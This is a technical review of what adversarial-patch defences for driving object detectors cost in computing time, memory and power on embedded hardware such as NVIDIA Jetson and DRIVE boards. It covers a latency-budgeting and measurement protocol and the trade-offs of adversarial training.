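# The computing cost of adversarial defences on embedded driving hardware

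## Onboard driving computers, adversarial attacks and the defences against them

Automated cars and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to recognise signs, vehicles and people. Someone who knows how these networks work can design an adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern that makes a network miss or misidentify an object. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most need extra time, memory and energy (together, their overhead) on the car's computer, which already has a heavy workload that it must complete many times a second.

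In a typical case, described in *AdROD* (2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The camera fed YOLO-small, a compact model from a widely used family of object detectors. Between 20 and 12 metres the patch had no effect, because the camera could not capture the pattern in enough detail. The attack succeeded in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres.

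On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer, the same detector processes 66.9 frames per second, or one about every 15 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so detection for one camera takes almost half the available time, and a second camera would take most of the rest. The strongest defence that Wu and colleagues tried runs ten varied copies of the detector on every frame. It reduced the average attack success rate on the private road to 2.5 per cent, but with it the Jetson processes only 5.4 frames per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 2 metres between results, compared with 17 centimetres with the undefended detector.

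### One frame from camera to brakes

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides a driving system into sensing, perception and decision layers. The camera captures a frame, and an image signal processor, a dedicated block on the chip, turns the raw sensor data into a colour image. Software then resizes the image to the network's input size (640 × 640 pixels in the stop-sign case).

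Detection comes next and normally runs on the GPU, because a neural network's work is mostly multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Some chips also have a deep learning accelerator that can take over part of this work. At each point of a dense grid over the image, YOLO predicts a box, an "objectness" score for whether anything is there, and a score for each class of object. The final confidence is the objectness score times the highest class score.

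A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for one stop sign, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. In Wu and colleagues' settings, it first discards every box with a confidence below 0.3. It then keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes any box whose intersection over union with it (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) is above 0.4, and repeats with the next most confident box. Some deployments build this step into the GPU program, while others copy the candidate boxes to the CPU. The amount of computation grows with the number of candidates, which latency attacks exploit to slow the system down.

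The tracker then links detections of the same object across frames. Wu and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which stores each object's position, size and rates of change. It predicts where the object should appear next and corrects the prediction when a matching detection arrives. The matrices are small and the steps sequential, so this usually runs on the CPU.

Planning and control software uses the tracked objects to brake and steer the car. The car in Wu and colleagues' simulator starts its stopping procedure once it has detected the sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. Rules like this suit a CPU, and NVIDIA (2025) says decision and control need fast single-thread performance. A neural-network planner runs on the GPU instead.

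Some systems combine these stages. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai in which a single network finds lane lines and the vehicle ahead and also plans the control outputs. A defence that corrects a detector's bounding boxes has no obvious place in such a system.

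For small research cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) allows 33 milliseconds for the network and 100 milliseconds for the whole path from image capture to motor command. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) describes the task scheduler in the company's driving software, which fixes its schedule in advance and does not interrupt a running task. A defence that occasionally runs long will therefore delay the tasks after it.

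### Vehicle computers and Jetson boards

Carmakers build on automotive computers such as NVIDIA's DRIVE Orin and its successor, DRIVE Thor. Researchers more often measure defences on Jetson boards, which NVIDIA sells for robotics and are much easier to obtain. The DRIVE figures below come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* and the two platform documents above. The Jetson Orin figures come from NVIDIA's product page, and the Jetson Thor figures come from TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. TOPS means trillions of operations per second, and INT8 means the operations use 8-bit whole numbers.

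| Computer | Peak compute | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE AGX Orin kit | 254 TOPS (INT8) | 32 GB | 200 GB/s | 200 W, whole kit |
| DRIVE AGX Thor kit | 1,000 TOPS (INT8) | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 350 W, whole kit |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 275 TOPS | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 157 TOPS | 16 GB | 102.4 GB/s | 10–40 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 67 TOPS | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
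| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2,070 teraflops | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W |

The power column mixes DRIVE figures, which cover a complete development kit, with Jetson figures, which cover modules with adjustable power limits. Ditty (2022), presenting the chip for NVIDIA, listed DRIVE Orin at 50 to 60 watts with air cooling and 100 watts with liquid cooling, well under the kit's 200 watts.

NVIDIA's rivals publish less about their chips. Mobileye rates its EyeQ6 High at 34 TOPS. *Meet EyeQ®6* (2022) gives the chip's power use only relative to the previous chip, as 25 per cent more power for three times the compute. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chipmaker, lists 560 TOPS for its Journey 6P but no memory size or wattage. Its newer Starry 6P reaches 650 TOPS with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Caixin Global's *Horizon Robotics Unveils 5 Nanometer Integrated Auto Chip* (2026).

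Jetson AGX Orin is close to DRIVE Orin in compute and bandwidth, so it is a fair stand-in. The Xavier in the stop-sign case is a generation older, and NVIDIA claims that Orin has up to eight times Xavier's performance. Processing times measured on a Xavier therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current car.

### Why peak operations do not predict latency

Dividing a network's operation count by the chip's TOPS usually gives far too low an estimate of latency, the time from a frame's arrival to its result. One reason is the number format. DRIVE Orin's 254 TOPS apply to 8-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA lists the same chip at 5.2 TOPS for the 32-bit arithmetic in which much research code runs. The 254 also combines 167 TOPS on the GPU with 87 on the deep learning accelerators, so a detector that runs only on the GPU can use at most 167. Horizon's 560 TOPS assume "1/2 sparsity", meaning that half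 the values are zeros the hardware can skip, and a network without those zeros is unlikely to reach that rate.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A layer of a network can finish no sooner than

$$t \geq \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

On DRIVE Orin the two terms are equal at about 1,270 operations per byte. On Thor the figure is about 3,660, because peak compute rose almost fourfold while bandwidth rose by 37 per cent. Any step that does less arithmetic per byte than its chip's figure is limited by memory bandwidth. Simple image filters do very little arithmetic per byte, so a defence that filters the image may gain much less from Thor than the increase in peak compute suggests.

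Some defences also add work that runs on the CPU instead of the GPU. JPEG compression, which some researchers use to blur out adversarial patterns, needs little arithmetic compared with a detector, but Wu and colleagues measured a runtime ratio (time per frame with the defence divided by time without it) of 6.7, which they attribute to encoding on the CPU. They report ratios so that their results do not depend on the device, but this works only if every part of the device speeds up equally. NVIDIA estimates that Thor's CPU has 2.3 times the performance of Orin's. Suppose JPEG also had a ratio of 6.7 on Orin and all the added time was CPU time. On Thor the ratio would then be about 4 if the detector sped up only as much as memory bandwidth did, and about 11 if it sped up as much as peak compute.

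Mobileye has long argued against ranking chips by TOPS, as in *Why TOPs Aren’t Tops When It Comes to AV Processors* (2020). It has an obvious interest in the argument because it sells chips with low ratings, but the argument seems right. Mobileye's *Compound AI* reports that the 34-TOPS EyeQ6 High processes over 1,000 frames per second on networks that label every pixel. NVIDIA's eightfold claim implies a similar peak for the Jetson AGX Xavier, which manages 66.9 frames per second on YOLO-small. The networks differ, so these figures don't show which chip is faster, but their similar ratings are clearly a poor guide to either speed. The 1,000 frames per second is also a measure of throughput, which a chip can raise by working on several frames at once without returning any single frame sooner.

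### What else uses the chip in 2026

Papers on defences typically time one detector on one video stream. NVIDIA's reference design for highly automated cars has 14 cameras, 9 radars, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and 12 ultrasonic sensors feeding two Thor computers, according to NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles*. If the Xavier had to process 14 cameras in turn, its 66.9 frames per second would allow fewer than five per camera. Lidar needs its own detection networks. The same chip may also run the dashboard. Horizon's Starry 6P handles both cabin and driving functions, and Qualcomm's *QAM8797P* describes the same combination for the Snapdragon Ride Elite.

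Driving models that combine vision and language add a different kind of load. They generate text or a driving plan from camera images one piece, or "token", at a time. NVIDIA promotes Thor for this use and Horizon advertises support for large models on the Journey 6 series, but neither company's product material includes the time such a model needs per decision. Memory bandwidth sets a lower bound on that time, because in plain one-token-at-a-time generation the chip reads all the model's weights from memory for every token. An illustrative model with 2 billion one-byte weights needs at least 7.3 milliseconds per token on Thor and 10 on Orin. A 20-token answer therefore takes at least 147 milliseconds on Thor and 200 on Orin, not counting image processing. Such a model would have to run less often than the detector, and while running it would compete with the detector and any defence for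 memory bandwidth.

### Adversarial examples, patches and adaptive attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Alterations tailored to the network have much more effect than random ones. Chen and colleagues altered the image region around the vehicle ahead and measured how much OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that vehicle changed. At distances under 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, while Auto-PGD, a method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the error, shifted it by 34.45 metres.

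That experiment changed pixels inside the computer. A patch needs no access to the computer, because the attacker changes the scene and the camera does the rest. Wu and colleagues write the resulting image as

$$X_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot X$$

where $X$ is the original image, $P$ is the patch, $A$ scales and positions it as the camera would see it, and the mask $M$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. To hide an object, the attacker searches for the $P$ that lowers the detector's confidence the most while keeping to colours that a printer can reproduce. Averaging the search over many sizes, positions and lighting conditions produces a patch that goes on working as the car moves.

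The attack success rate is the share of attacked frames in which the detector misses the object, misclassifies it or places its bounding box badly. These perception errors do not always affect how the vehicle drives. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70 per cent of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

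In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and optimises against the detector and the defence together. This matters when comparing how much computation defences need, because a defence that needs little may have done well only because the attacks in its tests weren't designed to get past it. For example, Wu and colleagues used a smooth-textured patch to get past a filter that looks for sharp, busy texture. When testing their own method, they assumed the attacker knew everything except the random numbers that the defence draws while running.

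### Where each kind of defence spends its time

The defences fall into five families according to where their cost lands:

- Training defences, chiefly adversarial training, show the network attacked images while it learns, so the cost falls in the data centre and the network in the car runs as fast as before.
- Image-cleaning defences filter, compress, mask or repaint each frame before detection, and the car pays for this on every frame whether or not anyone is attacking.
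- Repeated-inference defences run the detector many times on altered copies of a frame, or with altered weights, and combine the results, so their cost grows with the number of runs (some are certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result).
- On-demand defences run a cheap check on every frame and start an expensive defence only when the check raises an alarm, which keeps the average cost low but leaves the worst frames expensive.
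- Caps on work limit how many candidate boxes or objects the later stages will process, which takes almost no time but may drop real objects in a crowded scene.

One method can belong to more than one family. The ten-detector defence from the stop-sign case is repeated inference when it runs on every frame, but Wu and colleagues also built an on-demand version that runs only after a tracked object abruptly disappears.

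## Working out the compute available and measuring what a defence adds

Whether a car can afford one of these defences depends on how much time its computer has to spare. To find out, first set a deadline, the latest time at which a result is still useful to planning and control. Then run the undefended pipeline alongside everything else that will share the computer, and find its P99 latency, the latency that 99 per cent of frames stay within. The difference is the slack, which is the time a defence may use:

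$$\text{slack} = \text{deadline} - \text{P99 latency of the undefended pipeline}$$

The last step is to add the defence and measure the whole pipeline again in the same way. The defence fits if the new P99 latency is still within the deadline. Memory and power need their own budgets, because a defence can meet the deadline and still run out of memory or overheat the chip.

### Setting the deadline

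While the computer processes a frame, the car travels a distance equal to its speed times the latency. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), it travels 1.1 metres in 100 milliseconds and 37 centimetres in 33 milliseconds. At 120 km/h, it travels 3.3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

Planning may also rely on an image older than the latency. If the computer starts a new frame only after finishing the last one, each result stays in use until the next arrives, by which time its image is two processing times old. The ten-detector defence in the stop-sign case takes about 185 milliseconds per frame, so the car can be acting on an image up to about 370 milliseconds old. At 40 km/h, it travels 4.1 metres in that time.

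One way to set a deadline is to work backwards from the braking distance. For a car that travels at speed $v$, detects a hazard at range $R$ and brakes at a constant deceleration $a$, the time available before braking must begin is

$$t = \frac{R - v^2/2a}{v}$$

Suppose a car at 40 km/h detects a stop sign 20 metres away and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 12.3 metres to stop, so it can travel another 7.7 metres, or 0.69 seconds, before it must start braking. If the car waits for three detections, as in the simulator that Wu and colleagues used, the ten-detector defence takes 0.56 seconds to produce them, leaving 0.13 seconds for planning and for the brakes to respond. At 50 km/h the braking distance rises to 19.3 metres and the available time falls to 0.05 seconds. Even the undefended detector couldn't deliver three results that quickly from a camera running at 30 frames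 per second, so the car would have to detect the sign from further away or brake harder, with or without a defence.

Research papers tend to use round figures instead. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks that overload the tracker, gives the usual budget as 33 to 100 milliseconds per frame, depending on the workload and the system's architecture. Those figures match camera rates of 30 and 10 frames per second. Nguyen and colleagues set limits of 33 milliseconds for inference and 100 end to end, but for research cars that move at most 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues also use a 100-millisecond deadline, taken from a 2018 paper on driving hardware, but it covers perception only. A defended detector that takes 90 milliseconds would meet that deadline but would probably break a 100-millisecond end-to-end limit.

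Some tasks can be done with slower perception than these figures suggest. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a car with the ten-detector defence missed no stops at 40 km/h even when new perception results arrived only five times a second. But a stop sign doesn't move and is usually visible from a distance. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van leaves far less time to react, so this result can't justify a 200-millisecond deadline for driving in general.

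### Profiling the undefended pipeline

The measurement should start when a frame arrives and end when planning has the result, because timing only the neural network can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues published a log excerpt in which three consecutive unattacked frames took 22.3, 16.9 and 17.7 milliseconds to process, all within the 33-millisecond limit. But the frames' timestamps are 54 and 62 milliseconds apart, so the car was completing only about 17 frames per second. The cars update their motor commands every 50 milliseconds, which may explain some of the gap.

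Estimates from operation counts cannot replace measurement either. Nguyen and colleagues used the car's own computer to run two attacks. They estimated that a one-step attack would need about 2.3 times the network's normal computation, but it increased processing time by only 24 per cent. A ten-step attack, which they estimated at 23 times the normal computation, made processing take about 35 times as long.

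The ten-step attack also shows why frame rate is a poor proxy for latency. It ran on every third frame and reduced the frame rate by 68.5 per cent, making the average interval between frames about three times as long. Estimating latency from that average would badly understate the delay on the worst frames.

P99 latency is better but still fairly lenient. At 30 frames per second, a pipeline whose P99 latency exactly equals the deadline can deliver 18 late results a minute, and P99 doesn't measure how late they are. The longest frame time and the longest run of consecutive late frames are therefore worth recording too. Adding up the P99 latencies of separate stages doesn't reliably give the P99 latency of the whole pipeline, because a frame that is slow in detection may be quick in tracking.

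Some pipelines have no slack even before a defence is added. Gu and colleagues measured an undefended P99 latency of 41.4 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, which exceeds a 33-millisecond deadline by 8.4 milliseconds. They instead used a 50-millisecond threshold because the device could meet it, leaving 8.6 milliseconds of slack. That choice is reasonable for comparing defences, but a carmaker has to work out the deadline from the car's speed and braking.

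If the computer processes frames from several cameras in turn, the defences have to share the spare time in each cycle. With five cameras and 20 milliseconds to spare, a defence can add only 4 milliseconds to each frame.

A defence can slow the pipeline by more than its own running time, because it competes with other tasks for the processors. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that as more image-recognition networks ran at once on a Jetson Orin Nano, the CPU spent more time switching between threads and launching work on the GPU. The older Jetson Nano showed a similar trend. However, a defence may add less latency than its own running time if it runs on an otherwise idle accelerator while the GPU does something else.

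The background load has to be realistic to reveal this kind of competition. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes tests on a Jetson AGX Orin in which each process had four of the GPU's 16 multiprocessors. Processes running ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, did not interfere with each other because the network was too small to use its share fully. Nguyen and colleagues' cars also run ResNet-18, so a defence that causes no slowdown beside their network could still cause one beside a larger detector.

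### Memory capacity and bandwidth

The memory needed for a network's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. For YOLO-small, the standard method of generating varied detectors needs 635 million parameters, or 2.5 GB at four bytes each. The version Wu and colleagues developed to improve on it needs about 10 million, or 40 MB, compared with roughly 29 MB for the detector itself. The difference could decide whether the defence is usable on a Jetson Orin Nano, whose CPU and GPU share 8 GB of memory.

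Activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, occupy memory only while the network runs, so the figure to record is their peak memory use. A layer that outputs 32 channels at 320 × 320 pixels produces 13 MB of 32-bit numbers. Ten detectors can reuse that space if they run one after another, but running them in parallel to save time would take 131 MB for this layer alone.

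Defences that compute gradients (how the output changes with each input pixel) in the car need still more memory, because they have to keep the activations for a backward pass through the network. The closest measurements are of attacks that also compute gradients. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a peak of 95 MB for their network in normal use, 127 MB during the one-step attack and 178 MB during the ten-step attack. The memory in use beforehand was the same in all three cases, so the increase was entirely temporary. A defence that computes gradients would probably cause a similar temporary increase, which a budget that counts only the weights would leave out.

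Measured memory bandwidth is somewhat lower than the manufacturer's figure. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural-network speed and energy use on Jetson boards, reports a measured peak of 164.4 GB/s on the Jetson AGX Orin, about 80 per cent of the theoretical 204.8 GB/s. NVIDIA's own copying benchmark reached 175 GB/s on the same board.

The lower figure gives a quick check on defences that filter the image. A 1920 × 1080 colour frame takes up 25 MB in 32-bit numbers, so reading it from memory and writing it back moves 50 MB and takes at least 0.3 milliseconds. A filter that does this ten times takes at least 3 milliseconds per frame. For 14 cameras the total is at least 42 milliseconds, which is longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. Filtering after the frame has shrunk to 640 × 640 pixels would cut this to about 8 milliseconds. Combining passes would also reduce it.

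The CPU and GPU on these chips also share memory, so a defence that runs on the GPU can slow down a tracker on the CPU. *Ripple* (2026) measured this on NVIDIA's GB10, which has the same nominal bandwidth as Thor, 273 GB/s. A CPU program read memory at 150 to 151 GB/s while the GPU used data that fitted in its own 24 MB cache. When the GPU's data spilled into main memory, the CPU program slowed to 85 to 86 GB/s.

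A second experiment measured how long the CPU waits for a single item when each read depends on the one before. The average wait rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU was streaming data. The CPU was no slower and had no more cache misses, so the delay came from the memory. A tracker that works mostly from the CPU's cache would slow down little, but one that constantly looks up scattered data in main memory could take up to about twice as long.

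Writing data seems to reduce the combined bandwidth of the CPU and GPU more than reading it does. With a language model running on the GPU, the two together achieved about 257 GB/s when the CPU only read data, but 190 GB/s when it copied data. A defence that writes altered copies of each frame is closer to the copying case. Software can do little about this on the GB10, because the available priority settings cannot change the GPU's share of bandwidth.

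None of these memory experiments used a driving pipeline, and the size of the effect will depend on the detector, the tracker and the defence. An engineer can measure the effect by timing the tracker on the same detections with the defence's GPU work switched on and then off. Any extra time with it on is part of the defence's overhead, even though the defence's own timer would not record it.

### Power and heat

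A chip that reaches its power or temperature limit slows its clocks, so a defence that pushes the chip over its limit slows every task on the GPU, including those that ran there before the defence was added. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* moved its tests from the Orin Nano to the larger Jetson AGX Orin to remove power as a limiting factor, which suggests that the Nano's power limit was already affecting the results. The AGX's GPU runs at up to 1.3 GHz but was held at 1.02 GHz in the tests to match the Nano. A task limited entirely by the GPU's speed that takes 30 milliseconds at 1.3 GHz would take 38 milliseconds at 1.02 GHz.

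Heat builds up slowly, so short tests can miss throttling. Nguyen and colleagues logged temperatures to catch it, but each run lasted 13 seconds, which they acknowledge is too short to observe longer-term thermal effects. A test for a car should continue until the temperature stops rising, inside the enclosure the car will use and at the highest ambient temperature it has to tolerate.

Energy per frame is average power divided by frames per second. If a defence raises a board's power from 30 to 36 watts and the frame rate stays at 30 per second, energy per frame rises from 1 to 1.2 joules. If the frame rate also falls to 5.4 per second, each frame takes 6.7 joules, although the rise in average power is still only a fifth.

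### A measurement protocol

Gu and colleagues' set-up is a good example to follow. They used a Jetson AGX Orin in its highest power mode with locked clocks, and ran the detector in 16-bit arithmetic. They discarded the first 100 of 400 frames as warm-up, timed whole frames and repeated each condition five times. They then pooled the remaining 1,500 frames from the five runs to find the P99 latency, which left 15 frames above it. A single run of 300 frames would have left only three, and one interruption could have changed the result.

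They also synchronised their timing with the GPU. The CPU normally places work in the GPU's queue and carries on, so a timer on the CPU can stop before the GPU has finished, or even started. The program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock. Waiting after every stage shows how long each one takes, but it can also slow the pipeline because it stops the CPU and GPU from working at the same time. The figure to compare with the deadline should come from a run that waits only at the end of each frame.

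The order of tests can distort the results through memory use as well as warm-up. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust (2026) of the German Aerospace Center first processed their images one attack type at a time on a Jetson AGX Orin. They found that GPU warm-up and rising memory use affected the hardware readings. On long runs, the operating system's cache and the memory that NVIDIA's CUDA software holds for reuse both kept growing, and with large datasets the process eventually stalled.

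To avoid this, they processed one image of each type in turn, so that rising temperature and fragmented memory affected all types equally. After every image they also deleted intermediate data, synchronised the GPU and cleared the CUDA cache. Alternating is just as useful for comparing a defended pipeline with an undefended one. Clearing the cache is less suitable for timing, because CUDA keeps memory to avoid the delay of requesting it again. Doing so after each frame may make a pipeline look slower than it would be in the car, though a pipeline may eventually stall if the cache is never cleared. It is better to reserve the memory once at the start, as a deployed system would, and run for long enough to check that usage stays level.

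Bouhlal and Brust also converted their model to 16-bit arithmetic, but its performance dropped, so they went back to the original version to preserve the quality of its output. Someone who times a defence in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic but takes its accuracy and attack success rate from a 32-bit version is combining results from two different systems.

The power and memory readings came from tegrastats, NVIDIA's monitoring tool for Jetson boards, which reports on the whole board and cannot isolate one program. It was sampled every 10 milliseconds, so a 15-millisecond detector run would get only one or two readings. Energy per frame should therefore be measured over long runs with and without the defence.

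Putting this together, a test should:

1. Use the computer that will go in the car, in the power mode it will use, with the clocks locked for the first comparison.
2. Run the detector and the defence in the numerical precision that the car will use, and measure accuracy and attack success on those same versions.
3. Run all the cameras, the tracker, planning and any other software that shares the chip.
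4. Discard at least the first 100 frames, then alternate between the defended and undefended pipelines.
5. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer, and time from frame arrival to result.
6. Record the mean, P99 and longest latency, the number of missed deadlines, peak memory and energy per frame.
7. Repeat the test with the clocks unlocked, for long enough to reach a steady temperature.
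8. Include attacked frames, because some defences do more work when they detect an attack.

The locked-clock runs show what the defence itself costs, and the long run shows whether the car can sustain it.

### Converting runtime ratios to milliseconds

Many papers give only a runtime ratio. The defended time is the undefended time multiplied by that ratio. The added time, which must fit within the slack, is the undefended time multiplied by one less than the ratio. If a detector takes 14 milliseconds and the slack is 20 milliseconds, the highest ratio that fits is 1 + 20/14, or about 2.4.

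Wu and colleagues report both ratios and frame rates for the ten-detector and on-demand versions of their defence on the Xavier, so readers can check the conversion. If the computer handles one frame at a time, dividing 1,000 by the frame rate gives the milliseconds per frame. Dividing that time by the ratio gives the implied time for the undefended detector.

| Version | Runtime ratio | Frames per second | Time per frame | Implied undefended time |
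|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors on every frame | 13.11 | 5.4 | 185 ms | 14.1 ms |
| On-demand, average under attack | 5.08 | 13.9 | 72 ms | 14.2 ms |
| On-demand, no attack | 1.03 | 68.7 | 14.6 ms | 14.1 ms |

The three rows agree with one another, but elsewhere Wu and colleagues give the undefended detector's speed as 66.9 frames per second, or 14.9 milliseconds per frame. The difference is too large to be a rounding error. By that figure, the on-demand version would be faster than the undefended detector. The two figures may come from separate runs, or from timers that cover slightly different steps.

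The ten-detector version's converted time is 185 or 196 milliseconds, depending on the baseline, and both are too slow for a 100-millisecond deadline. The on-demand version's 3 per cent overhead is about 0.4 milliseconds, half the difference between the two baselines, so the paper supports calling the overhead very small but not giving a precise figure.

The ratio of 5.08 is also an average. Wu and colleagues conclude from the corresponding 13.9 frames per second that the on-demand version meets their 100-millisecond deadline. But by their own breakdown of the computation, a frame on which the defence runs $k$ extra detectors has a ratio of $1.21k + 1.03$. A frame with five extra detectors takes 100 milliseconds with the lower baseline and 106 with the higher one, and a frame with all ten takes at least 185. The average therefore doesn't show that the defence meets the deadline on its busiest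 frames.

As the JPEG example for Thor showed, a ratio may not hold on another device when the defence runs on the CPU and the detector on the GPU. If all the added work is on the CPU, and the new device's GPU runs the detector $s_g$ times faster while its CPU runs the defence $s_c$ times faster, the ratio changes from $r$ to

$$r' = 1 + (r - 1)\,\frac{s_g}{s_c}$$

JPEG compression adds about 80 milliseconds to the 14.1-millisecond detector on the Xavier, so the detector takes 6.7 times as long with the defence as without it. On a hypothetical device with a GPU four times as fast and a CPU twice as fast, the defence would add 40 milliseconds to a detector that takes 3.5. The ratio would rise to 12.4 although the added time had halved, so someone comparing only the ratios would wrongly conclude that the defence took longer on the second device.

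The ratio of defence time to detector time can also rise on a single device, even if the defence takes as long as before. For example, converting the detector to 8-bit arithmetic may make it much faster without affecting a defence that runs on the CPU. Separate CPU and GPU times in milliseconds, along with the name of the device, are much more useful than the ratio for estimating how long the defence would take on different hardware.

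### How often researchers have accounted for overhead

In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in driving systems, eight of which proposed defences. They credited four of the eight with negligible timing overhead and two with negligible use of computing resources. A defence could qualify because its design adds no work in the car, as with adversarial training, and one with a large measured overhead would not qualify, so these counts don't show how many papers measured overhead. One of the eight, which compares lidar detections with those from a stereo camera, could not keep up with the sensors' frame rate in its own tests. For several others, Shen and colleagues could not tell from the papers whether the timing was acceptable.

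More recent papers by Wu and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues include timings from Jetson boards, though two papers are too few to show how common this has become. Nguyen and colleagues left defences out of their March 2026 experiments, mainly because they wanted a clean, repeatable comparison between attacks. They also wrote that heavy defences would exceed the computing and timing limits of their cars, but they did not measure any. The claim is plausible, because in their log excerpt the network takes 17 to 22 of the 33 milliseconds allowed, and the remaining 11 to 16 are not enough to run it again.

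## Defences built in during training

A car whose computer has no slack can still use adversarial training, because all the extra work happens before the network reaches the car.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within set limits. For patches, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write this as

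$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta \odot M),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct boxes and labels. The attacker's change to the pixels is $\delta$, the mask $M$ confines it to the patch, and $\beta$ is the most that any pixel may change. The inner maximisation plays the attacker and the outer minimisation trains the detector to withstand the result.

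Training can only approximate the image change that raises the loss most, by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that increases it. With ten adjustments, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Li and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation with FreeAT, which gets the gradients for the pixels and the weights from the same backward pass. It uses each batch of images eight times in a row, strengthening the attack each time, and makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset.

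The training changes the values of the detector's weights but not their number or the network's layers, so the network needs the same memory and does the same arithmetic per frame. Only non-maximum suppression might slow down, if the new weights produce more candidate boxes, so the detector is still worth timing.

Li and colleagues' training took 38 to 48 hours on eight NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPUs, or 304 to 384 GPU-hours, depending on the detector. They call this comparable to standard training, but their comparison times (26 to 34 hours) come from an earlier adversarial training method. They started from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, that other researchers had already trained adversarially. They left out YOLO because no such backbone was available for it. Wu and colleagues did train YOLO-small against stop-sign patches with good results, so an adversarially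 trained backbone may matter mainly for broader training. A carmaker with a custom network should still allow for the computing time needed to train one.

### Accuracy on unattacked images

Adversarial training usually makes a detector slightly worse on ordinary images. In Wu and colleagues' tests, mAP fell 4 per cent, from 0.562 to 0.539, at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5. Averaged over stricter thresholds, it fell 7 per cent, from 0.371 to about 0.345. The larger relative drop suggests that the trained detector also places its boxes less precisely.

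Li and colleagues found a smaller loss in person detection, from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent average precision (the single-class version of mAP) on one dataset, and a gain on another. These changes are small, but they affect every frame the car processes, while an attack may never occur.

### Attacks outside the training set

The protection can be very narrow. Wu and colleagues trained a detector only on stop signs carrying patches, then attacked other objects as well:

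| Attacked object | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, trained on stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, four attacks | 38–85% | 9–19% |
| Traffic light, two attacks | 44–73% | 23–48% |
| Car, two attacks | 87–91% | 50–61% |
| Person, two attacks | 59–69% | 65–68% |

The training gave people no useful protection, and square patches on people succeeded more often than before. However, Wu and colleagues used this detector as a baseline for their own defence, and a carmaker would presumably train on more than one kind of object.

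Li and colleagues trained on many kinds of attack, and their results show that variety matters too. They tested the detector on people wearing clothing with an adversarial pattern that covers most of the body and was absent from training. Against one such pattern, average precision was 0.2 per cent without a defence and 1.6 per cent after training on square patches alone. Adding faint noise across the whole training image raised it to 24.9 per cent. It reached about 60 per cent when they also split each patch into pieces and kept the half with the most influence on the loss. The same method reached only 16.8 per cent on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, so a defence that works well on one architecture may not work as well on another.

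### Successive generations of patches against YOLOv10

An attacker can also adapt to the training. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) optimised patches to hide people from YOLOv10, retrained the detector on them, optimised new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated this for several generations. They tried one or three new patches per generation, and trained the detector on either the newest patches alone or all the patches so far.

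Accuracy on clean images barely changed, with average precision at 0.58 or 0.59 throughout. Plain grey patches, used to measure the effect of covering part of a person without an optimised pattern, lowered average precision to 0.52. When each generation of the detector trained on one new patch and no older ones, optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Training on three patches per generation helped, but each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the patches that the predecessor had trained on. Keeping all the older patches in training solved that problem, but the detectors still recovered only part of the accuracy lost to newer patches.

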